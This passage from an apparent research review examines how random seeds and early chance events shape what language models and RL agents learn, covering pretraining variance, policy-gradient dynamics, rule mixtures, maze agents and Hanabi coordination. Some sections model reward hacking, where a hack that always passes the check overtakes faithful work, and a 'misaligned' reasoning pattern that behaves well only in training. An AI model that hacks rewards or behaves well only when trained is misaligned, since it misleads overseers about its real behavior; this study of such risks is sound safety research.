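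As with the hundred hypothetical maze policies, an average would not show this split. If 70% of the six-layer runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their mean would be 70%, the same as that of the three-layer models, even though no six-layer run would score near 70%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Repeating its pretraining 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights and continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, some runs still failed and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs learned the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B,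 a model three times as large, learned it reliably with 10% MMLU data.

A pass-or-fail score can create two groups artificially by turning small differences into success or failure. But the distribution of the models' loss on the MMLU answers, a continuous measure, also had more than one peak ($p < 0.001$). The distribution of their training loss had only one, so the split was not visible there. The experiment shows how new upper layers relearn a skill, so full pretraining runs with different seeds might vary more or less.

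### Attention patterns and sudden learning

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of language models at the point in training when a skill appears. A transformer contains many attention heads, and each determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. The study used Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

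One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next number should be 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct answer stayed low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, without changing the earlier model's weights. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the rest of the computation. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. These results explain what changed at the jump, but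 not why one seed reached it earlier than another.

An artificial task suggests why the timing is so random. The model sees 16 random bits and must report whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and a choice that includes two of the right bits is no better than one that includes none, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. During training, the loss barely changes for long periods and then drops suddenly, at times that depend on the seed. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the attention heads toward the right bits, the models learned almost immediately.

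Averaging across runs also hides this timing. If ten runs each learn a skill suddenly but at evenly spaced times, the average success rate climbs steadily in steps of 10 percentage points, although no single run improves gradually. The evidence covers simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, mostly with one test prompt per skill. Different prompts for the same skill gave different times, so the measured time at which a run learns a skill depends partly on the prompt.

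### How stable pretraining is overall

Pretraining looks much more stable when researchers measure broad performance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the original ones, with nine new seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes. The seeds changed the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy along similar paths, and statistics of their weights passed through the same phases at about the same times.

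Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Two outliers scattered at random would fall in the same size group about 18% of the time, so this doesn't show that larger models are less stable. The weight statistics of both runs departed from the usual path long before their scores fell, but predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the statistics don't yet provide a practical warning.

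These results are compatible with random timing of individual skills. A broad test depends on many skills, so those a run learns early partly offset those it learns late. The models also agreed less than their similar accuracy suggests. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found a value of about 0.5. For questions with four equally common answers, two runs with this kappa give the same answer about 62% of the time.

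Whether larger models differ less between runs depends on the measure. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token. The runs converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and substantial differences remained when only the initial weights varied. The models' ability to predict text was relatively stable, so it did not reliably indicate how much their other abilities varied.

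### What remains unknown for RL

All of these experiments used supervised training or next-token prediction on data that did not depend on the model. Kwok and colleagues could give both copies the same batches after changing one copy's weights, but an RL policy with changed weights would collect different rollouts and so learn from different data. The experiments therefore don't show how long the sensitive early period lasts in RL, or whether it ends at all.

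The barrier doesn't carry over directly to RL either, because there is no fixed set of training data on which to compare the losses of two policies. A researcher could instead measure the expected return of policies along the line between the two. But even if every mixture of two maze policies reached the yellow line, that wouldn't show whether the two policies prefer the gem or the red line in the test mazes.

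## How reinforcement learning amplifies early chance

Unlike a supervised network, an RL policy learns from its own attempts, so a chance event early in training changes what it tries next and therefore what it can learn. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes a vicious cycle in which a bad update worsens the policy, which then collects data that lead to worse updates. The same feedback can favor one of two equally good ways of doing a task, and the reward does nothing to correct this.

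### Two ways to succeed

Geodesic, an AI safety organization in Cambridge, UK, studied the smallest version of this problem in a 2026 post. The policy chooses among three actions. Actions 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1, and action 3 fails and earns 0. Each action has one adjustable number $\eta_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

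The average reward is $\bar R = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $\eta_i$ makes action $i$ more likely and the others less likely. Specifically, $\partial \pi_j/\partial \eta_i$ is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ when $j = i$ and $-\pi_i\pi_j$ otherwise. The effect on the average reward is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i (r_i - \bar R).$$

Training moves each logit in the direction that raises the average reward. With very small steps, this gives

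$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = \pi_i (r_i - \bar R).$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's current average. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the policy learns about an action only by taking it. If two actions have the same advantage but one is twice as likely, its update is twice as large.

Since $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = \eta_1 - \eta_2$, subtracting the two updates gives

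$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - \bar R).$$

If action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, its lead grows even though both actions earn the same reward. The drift slows as the average reward $\bar R$ approaches its maximum, because the probability of failure, $1 - \bar R$, shrinks. Once the policy always succeeds, it stops learning and keeps its current split between the two actions.

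Suppose action 1 starts at 6% and action 2 at 4%. Solving the equations gives:

| Success rate | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ratio | Training time (step size × number of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 90% | 73% | 17% | 4.4 | 17 |
| 99% | 91% | 8% | 12 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 36 | 540 |

Most of the change in the shares happens while the policy is still learning to succeed. After that, the ratio keeps growing, but very slowly.

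### One lucky success

If the two actions start exactly level, the equation keeps them level forever. A real run doesn't follow the exact gradient, though. It estimates the gradient from a batch of $K$ rollouts, of which $n_i$ happen to take action $i$. With step size $\alpha$ and average batch reward $\bar r$, the update becomes

$$\Delta\eta_i = \alpha\,\frac{n_i}{K}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The observed share $n_i/K$ has replaced the probability $\pi_i$, and chance enters through that share.

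A policy that starts at $(0.05, 0.05, 0.90)$ and samples 8 rollouts per batch has a $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ chance of no success in its first batch. In that case every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. The chance of exactly one success is $8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.38$.

Suppose the batch's one success is action 1. The batch average is 1/8, so $\eta_1$ rises by $\alpha \times \frac18 \times \frac78 \approx 0.11\alpha$, $\eta_3$ falls by the same amount and $\eta_2$ doesn't change. With a step size of 2, the probabilities become 7.4%, 6.0% and 86.6%. Action 2 is likelier than before because the failing action became less likely, but it is now less likely than action 1. The next success has a 55% chance of being action 1, which would widen the gap again.

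A batch preserves the tie if it contains equal numbers of the two successful actions, but about 87% of the batches that change the policy contain more of one than the other.

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. GRPO then divides this difference, called the advantage, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one answer in eight succeeds, the division raises that answer's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, so at the same learning rate the first lucky success moves the policy three times as far as it would without the division.

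Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same feedback for GRPO. They find that the expected change in $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ is proportional to $A^+(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$, where $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct answer. They conclude that the divergence accelerates as the gap widens, but this is true only while $A^+$ does not fall too much. In a large group with success rate $p$, $A^+ = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. At 99% success it is still about 0.1, compared with 0.01 without the division by the standard deviation, so GRPO's drift slows later than the table suggests. Once every answer in a group is correct, the reward produces no update.

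### Noise and starting odds

Larger batches and smaller steps both reduce the spread between runs. At the tied start, $n_1 - n_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1K}$, so one update moves $\eta_1 - \eta_2$ by a random amount of roughly $0.9\alpha\sqrt{0.1/K}$. With a smaller step size, the policy needs more updates to get equally far, and the random parts of those updates partly cancel. Over a fixed training time $T$ there are $T/\alpha$ updates, and the random movement adds up to about

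$$0.9\sqrt{\frac{0.1\,\alpha T}{K}}.$$

Making the batch four times as large, or the steps a quarter of the size, halves the spread between runs. This estimate works only near the start, before the feedback dominates. In Geodesic's simulations, final policies also spread less widely when batches are larger and the learning rate is lower. According to *Small steps no more* (2025), a large learning rate can quickly raise the logit of some action, after which the gradient is small and progress stalls.

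With less noise, the policy still keeps only one of the two actions, and the starting probabilities determine which. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, using five seeds for each set of starting probabilities. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, every run came to favor one of them, with one output favored in three runs and the other two in one each. When their starting shares were 41%, 32% and 27%, all five runs came to favor the first output. The same happened, but faster, when the shares were 57%, 29% and 14%.

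A recipe that produces a different winner up to 45% of the time could still give the same winner in five runs, so the 41% start may be less decisive than it looks. Still, the seed should matter most when the alternatives start with nearly equal odds. Developers can measure those odds before RL begins by sampling from the starting checkpoint, which makes them useful for forecasting.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn. In the standard version, someone draws a ball and puts it back along with another of the same color. Starting from one red ball and one blue, the first draw raises the drawn color's share from 1/2 to 2/3, while the thousandth draw barely changes the share. The share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The analogy explains why the first draws matter so much, but the softmax policy also has a drift that keeps raising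 the leader's probability.

An action whose probability falls very low also supplies little data. With 8 rollouts per batch, an action with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of batches. In the softmax model, the policy is unlikely to recover such an action, though it could if the action were sampled several times in a row. Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible at this point, which is slightly too strong for this model.

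### Other update rules

Whether the lead grows depends on the learning algorithm. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. For the softmax policy, this cancels the factor $\pi_i$ in the ordinary gradient and leaves $d\eta_i/dt = r_i$. The logits of two equally rewarded actions then rise at the same rate, so actions that start at probabilities of 6% and 4% keep their ratio of 3 to 2 throughout training.

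With sampled updates, however, the natural gradient can do worse than the ordinary one. Chung and colleagues tested it on a choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0, with 100 runs at each of three step sizes. They subtracted a fixed baseline of −1 from the reward, so even the zero-reward action counted as better than expected, and each update made the policy more likely to repeat the action it had just taken. The policy settled on the zero-reward action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. With a better baseline, the natural gradient reliably finds the action with the higher reward.

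*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains such failures by how quickly an algorithm raises an action's probability toward 1 when it keeps sampling that action. If the probability rises fast enough, a long run of one bad action can, with positive probability, stop the policy from ever sampling the others again. Ordinary softmax policy gradient raises the probability more slowly and avoids this outcome.

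*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that basic policy gradient loses diversity, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly, loses less. The neural networks that developers train with PPO or GRPO don't match any of these simple cases exactly. Their actions share weights, so making one action more likely in one situation also changes many other action probabilities. The three-action model shows that chance can grow into a lasting difference, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in a real network.

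### A better-paid action that starts behind

Geodesic also considered two successful actions with unequal rewards. One is to do a task faithfully, which works on 80% of problems and so earns 0.8 on average. The other is a hack that always passes the check and earns 1. Writing $\pi_F$ and $\pi_H$ for their probabilities, the update rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_F}{\pi_H} = \pi_F(0.8 - \bar R) - \pi_H(1 - \bar R).$$

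While the average reward is below 0.8, faithful work gains on the hack whenever

$$\frac{\pi_F}{\pi_H} > \frac{1-\bar R}{0.8-\bar R}.$$

At the start of training, when almost every attempt fails, the right side is about 1.25, so a policy that is even moderately more likely to work faithfully than to hack will learn to work faithfully first. But this threshold rises to 5 when the average reward reaches 0.75, and it grows without bound as the average reward approaches 0.8. The hack therefore eventually comes to dominate from any starting point where its probability isn't exactly zero.

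A developer who stops training early may therefore see a faithful policy, even though a longer run would have produced one that hacks. With sampled rollouts, the time of the switch also varies between runs, because a policy that would otherwise have stayed faithful can find the hack by chance in an early batch. This is one way the seed could affect when reward hacking begins, which *SimHack* (Deng et al.) tries to forecast.

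### Rules that act alike in training

So far the alternatives have been visible actions. The same mathematics applies to underlying rules or motives, such as going to the yellow thing and going to the line in the maze. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a policy as a weighted mixture of rules:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y \mid x) + \cdots$$

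Here $x$ is the prompt or situation, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_i$ is a rule that covers training and all other conditions. The weights $w_i$ are the softmax of logits $\eta_i$, as the action probabilities were. If $r_i$ is the average reward of rule $i$ in training, the average reward of the mixture is $\sum_i w_i r_i$, so training changes the weights in the same way it changed the probabilities of the three actions.

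Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results about this model, assuming that the rules themselves stay fixed, the rewards aren't all equal and training follows the exact gradient:

- **Concentration:** the weight of every rule that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
- **Amplification:** if two rules both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases.

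The first result follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). The second appears to be new. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less likely of two best rules disappears or levels off.

In the model of Barzdukas and colleagues, whichever of the best rules is leading ends up with all the weight. The updates $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$ add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. As the logits of the worse rules fall without limit, the logits of the best rules must together rise without limit. But Barzdukas and colleagues show that $e^{-\eta_2} - e^{-\eta_1}$ stays constant when rules 1 and 2 earn the same. If rule 1 leads, this constant is positive, so $\eta_2$ cannot rise without limit, and only the leading rule's logit can. The table above shows how slowly this can happen.

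None of this depends on what the rules do outside training. Geodesic simulated a policy with three patterns of internal reasoning: an ineffective one that mostly fails, an aligned one that does the task everywhere, and a misaligned one that does the task in training but mostly fails elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the aligned and misaligned patterns had identical training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well off-distribution.

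Chance in the rollouts works differently here than it did with visible actions. After a response $y$ with advantage $A$, the logit of rule $i$ changes in proportion to

$$A\, w_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_w(y \mid x)} - 1\right).$$

If two rules give $y$ the same probability, the brackets are equal and each rule gets credit in proportion to its current weight. Two rules with equal weights then get equal credit from every rollout, so sampling can't favor either one. In the maze, the color rule and the shape rule make the same moves with the same probabilities, so a preference for one would need another source. The random initialization could favor one rule, or the rules' move probabilities could differ early in training, when the network still follows both badly.

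When a language model writes out its reasoning, the rollout can contain evidence of its motive. One successful answer may include reasoning about what the user needs, while another includes reasoning about how to pass the check. Training reinforces whichever text the model happened to sample, so one lucky success can again favor one kind of reasoning over another that works equally well.

The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward determines a model's motives even less than it determines its actions, since a model that is nice and one that is only pretending can act identically throughout training. It cites evidence that training on correct results can still increase reward hacking if the reasoning behind them contains thoughts about exploits. It acknowledges that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effect of motives from that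 of actions, and that "motive" may be a label people put on patterns of behavior.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that actually contains a mixture of rules by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on four-option school science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half of the training answers, the model called itself Alice, answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions. In the other half, it called itself Bob and did the reverse. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

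They then applied RL to A questions only, rewarding the correct answer but not the name. After training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Over five seeds, average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for B questions but had stopped using the rule that answers them. Training on B questions instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy on A questions to 0.

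The accuracy figures were measured by always taking the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs that sampled the answers instead, accuracy on A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected if Alice's share of the mixture rose from 50% to 100%.

The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, whose accuracy on A rose from 46% to 92% while its accuracy on B fell to zero. It also held when the language of reasoning, English or Chinese, replaced the names. Under one rule the model reasoned in English and answered only A questions, and under the other it reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. Although the reward did not depend on the language, after RL on B the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

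These experiments demonstrate concentration but provide little evidence about the role of chance. Alice earned reward on the A questions and Bob earned none, so the difference in reward determined the outcome, and every seed led to the same rule. A developer who knew the mixture could have predicted this without training a model.

Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes closer to a tie in reward. They labeled questions with years and built three rules that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The fine-tuning data contained these rules in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, respectively. They then applied RL to questions from 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 rules answer. The 2025 rule ended up with 81% of the responses, so its lead over the 2026 rule grew from 3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data to at least 4.3 to 1. This fits the amplification result,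 although the rewards may not have been quite equal, because the model had seen fewer examples of the 2026 rule and may have answered less accurately when following it.

The choice between these two rules mattered outside training. The 2026 rule would have earned about the same reward on the 2025 questions and would also have worked on the 2026 ones, but the trained model did badly on the 2026 questions until Barzdukas and colleagues trained it on those too.

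### From built-in rules to ordinary models

Fine-tuning created the rules in all of these experiments. An ordinary pretrained model may not contain separate rules with stable weights, and RL can change the rules themselves as well as the balance between them. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their demonstrations as artificial and had difficulty making them more natural in several respects at once.

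There is some evidence of similar selection in models that were not built to study it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) followed a language model that solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. During RL, prose steadily replaced code. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO so that rarer correct answers get larger updates, and trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Given 64 attempts at each problem, these models solved 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more problems on average than models trained with ordinary GRPO. One would expect this gain if ordinary GRPO had been discarding workable solutions.

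However, a single rule doesn't always take over. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can route different problems to different strategies that were present in the pretraining data. The three-action model leaves this out because it has only one situation. In a real model, an early accident could affect how the model handles one kind of problem but not the others.

A loss of variety within a run also differs from variation between runs. If every run of a recipe abandons code for prose, the outcome is easy to forecast. The seed matters only if some runs keep the code, which requires the alternatives to be close in both reward and starting probability. Geodesic states that its toy models don't prove that these effects occur in language models. It also leaves open how runs from one checkpoint spread out and how much of that spread the first few updates determine. Answering this requires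 repeated training with different seeds, which researchers have done more often for game-playing agents than for language models.

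## Differences between seeds in deep RL agents

In the original maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 test attempts, and reported that its behavior was consistent across several seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced this result, then trained many more agents and found that the consistency depended on the objects in the test.

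### A simpler maze and a hundred agents

The original test was flawed because the program shrinks each picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the policy receives it, so an object in a large maze covers a few pixels at most. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared in about half and the gem in about a fifth. Since the line was often missing from the picture, going to the gem is weak evidence of a preference for color. The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

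Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and fixed the maze size at five squares by five. They removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended each attempt when the agent reached either object. They trained 100 agents per condition for 10 million steps each. Agents within a condition differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. Every agent played the same 1,000 new mazes in each test.

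The researchers measured preference as the share of attempts in which the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent with a clear goal sometimes steps on the other object first by accident. To estimate how often, they added an invisible object to mazes with a yellow line, and the agent crossed it on about 20% of its trips to the line. They therefore treated a score of 80% as a full preference for an object and 20% as a full preference for the other.

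The measure of competence was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps and a random one about 96. Getting stuck in a few mazes can give an agent a high average even if it does well in the rest, but this was rare.

When a preference score is measured over 1,000 mazes, its standard deviation due to chance is at most $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. Scores of 20% and 80% therefore reflect a real difference between two policies.

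The same 100 agents, all trained to reach a yellow line, gave very different results depending on the color of the test line:

| Yellow gem against | Preference | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Most agents strongly prefer the gem; several have no preference | Mostly intact |
| Green line | Many prefer the line, others the gem | Mostly intact |
| Blue line | The gem | Some agents get much worse |

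A developer who tested agents only with the red line would conclude that this recipe produces agents that follow color, with a few exceptions. The green line also offers a choice between the old shape and the old color, but the agents split between the two, and both groups include fully competent agents. Seeds that agree on one stress test may still disagree on another, even a very similar one.

### Which color channel the agent uses

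Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to the policy receiving each picture as separate color grids. In training, an agent can find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green one.

On a black background, the choice of grid determines which test objects the policy can detect:

| Grid the policy uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
|---|---|---|---|
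| Red | Both | Only the gem | Only the red line |
| Green | Only the gem | Both | Only the green line |

In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that uses this grid would therefore be expected to choose the line, its familiar goal, over a gem of an unfamiliar shape. An agent that uses the red grid can't detect the green line and goes to the gem. An agent's apparent preference for color or shape may therefore depend mostly on which grid it happens to use.

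By this reasoning, the red-line and green-line tests should mirror each other, but in the first experiment they did not. The mazes had textured backgrounds whose colors were spread unevenly across the three grids, which may have made the line easier to find in one grid than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. Changing the background, which is part of the recipe, altered how the seeds divided, although the task and the reward stayed the same.

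They then gave these agents a direct choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both grids. If the choice of grid explains the earlier results, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They confirmed this with a linear regression ($R^2 = 0.56$).

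Measurement noise of 1.6 points is too small to explain much of the rest. Some agents seem to have learned other rules. The agent trained with seed 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green grid wouldn't detect the red line and would go to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned the shape of the line as well as its color.

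Another of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments is harder to reconcile with their explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, so the agents had no choice of grid, and the researchers expected them to agree. But when the agents were tested with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. In the red grid, the yellow line is identical to the training goal and the gem is not, so using that grid gives an agent no reason to prefer the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this result, but the seed evidently affects more than which grid an agent uses.

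### Outliers among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three color channels and so gives an agent more ways to find it. They ran each agent through 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Each test produced a preference score and a competence score, for a total of 22 scores per agent. They looked for unusual agents by sorting these scores and by using clustering and outlier-detection software.

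Agent 439 was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent 2875 did worse than random when both objects were lines of a single pure color, though it navigated well to purple lines. Two agents did not distinguish the white training line from a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid.

The strong preferences are real properties of the policies. Across the 5,632 preference scores from the 512 agents, chance would typically move even the most extreme score by only about 6 points, far less than a strong preference requires.

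The rate of "one in 500" is much less certain. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had decided in advance to look for agents like 439, finding one among 512 would put the true rate between 0.005% and 1.1%, at 95% confidence. But they chose what to describe after looking through 22 measures and other quantities calculated from them, and in any large set of runs, some agent will be the most extreme on one of so many measures. A fair test would define the behavior first and then train new agents. If the true rate is one in 512, another 512 agents would include at least one case about 63% of the time.

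A developer who plans to use one policy may care more about the probability of any strange behavior than about the rate of a particular one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten unusual agents among the 512 and attribute one to chance. The other nine are about 2% of the runs, although a different definition of "unusual" would change that figure.

### A partner from another run

A new partner can also change the conditions an agent faces. In self-play, one learner controls all the players during training, so each player's partner always follows the same conventions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied cross-play, where agents from separate training runs have to cooperate without having practiced together.

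In the simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and both receive 1 point if they choose the same one. The levers are identical, so two strangers can only choose at random, and they match a tenth of the time.

Now suppose that one lever gives 0.9 points instead of 1. A self-play agent learns to choose one of the nine levers that give 1 point, since it always matches itself. All nine are equally good, so which one it learns depends on the seed. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9-point lever, which is the only one that separately trained agents can distinguish from the rest. But an agent playing with itself scores 0.1 points less with that lever, so self-play never trains it to choose it.

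The nine levers are symmetric, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been randomly swapped in this way:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies of the two players, $J$ is their expected return and $\phi$ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. Suppose that an agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability $p$. It matches its relabeled partner on that lever with probability $p^2$. If both choose one of the other levers, they match one time in nine, so the expected return is

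$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This is 0.11 at $p = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $p = 1$. In experiments with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both with themselves and with each other. Self-play agents earned 1 with themselves but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players together build five stacks, one per color, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one color or number. The game ends early if the team makes three wrong plays.

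A hint can also carry a message beyond its literal meaning. Two players could agree that a red hint means "play your first card" and a blue hint means "discard it". Swapping the colors gives an equally good convention, and there are 120 ways to relabel five colors. In self-play, chance events early in training can favor one version, which later training reinforces. The agent then interprets its own hints correctly, but an agent from another run may interpret them differently. In one pair, an agent used a color hint to mean that its partner should discard the first card, but the partner took it to mean "play the second".

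Other-Play shuffles the colors separately for each player in every training game, so one player's red may be the other's green. A message that depends on a particular color can't reach the partner reliably, so training can't reinforce it. The literal content of a hint, that these cards share a color, is the same under any shuffle.

The table gives average scores for agents trained with SAD, the strongest RL method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card in the agent's own hand was playable.

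| Training method | With itself | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but their scores with partners from other runs range from 2.52 to 22.07. Measuring self-play more precisely would not reveal this difference, because an agent playing with itself never encounters an unfamiliar convention.

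Differences in architecture, as well as seed, contributed to the fall to 2.52. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained three seeds of each of four network architectures, so about 82% of the pairings combined different architectures. An existing self-play agent that they used in another test gives a clearer measure of the seed's effect. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed. They had chosen this agent for its good cross-play, so a typical agent trained the same way would probably lose more than 3 points.

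They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with this agent and one with their best Other-Play agent. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three ($p = 0.004$). Because this compares only two policies, each chosen for its cross-play score, it is only indirect evidence about the training methods, but it suggests that agents that cooperate well with agents from other training runs can also cooperate better with people.

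Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent trained with it used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colors doesn't change what this hint means, but a partner from another run has no way to know the meaning. Larger networks trained with SAD and Other-Play developed more varied strategies and cooperated less well across runs, while three seeds of the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly.

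Other-Play also requires someone to specify the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training a series of agents. The first agent learns to play with a partner that acts at random. This partner's hints carry no hidden message, so the agent learns to rely on their literal content. The second agent learns to play well with the first, the third with the second, and so on. Since every run begins with the same random partner, separate runs should in principle arrive at compatible policies.

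When Cui and colleagues trained the agents one at a time, each adapted too closely to a fixed partner, and arbitrary conventions returned. Training all the agents at once reduced this problem and gave competitive cross-play scores over five seeds.

### Cross-play as a test

Cross-play between seeds is an easy way to test whether an agent can cooperate with partners it didn't train with. But in practice, such a partner would probably come from another developer, whose code would differ in many small ways. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these differences make cooperation harder than a change of seed alone does.

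They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative game. The versions differed in details such as network architecture, weight initialization, and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight seeds of each version and discarded the 11 versions that scored below 5 points in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents from different seeds of the same version averaged 4.89 points when playing together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

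The similarity suggests that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more resource-intensive test. The published intervals leave room for a small effect. If the two averages are treated as independent, different versions could lower the score by up to about 0.33 points, or 7%. The result covers one game and one basic learning algorithm. The agents were also trained specifically to avoid private conventions, so the result may not hold for ordinary self-play.

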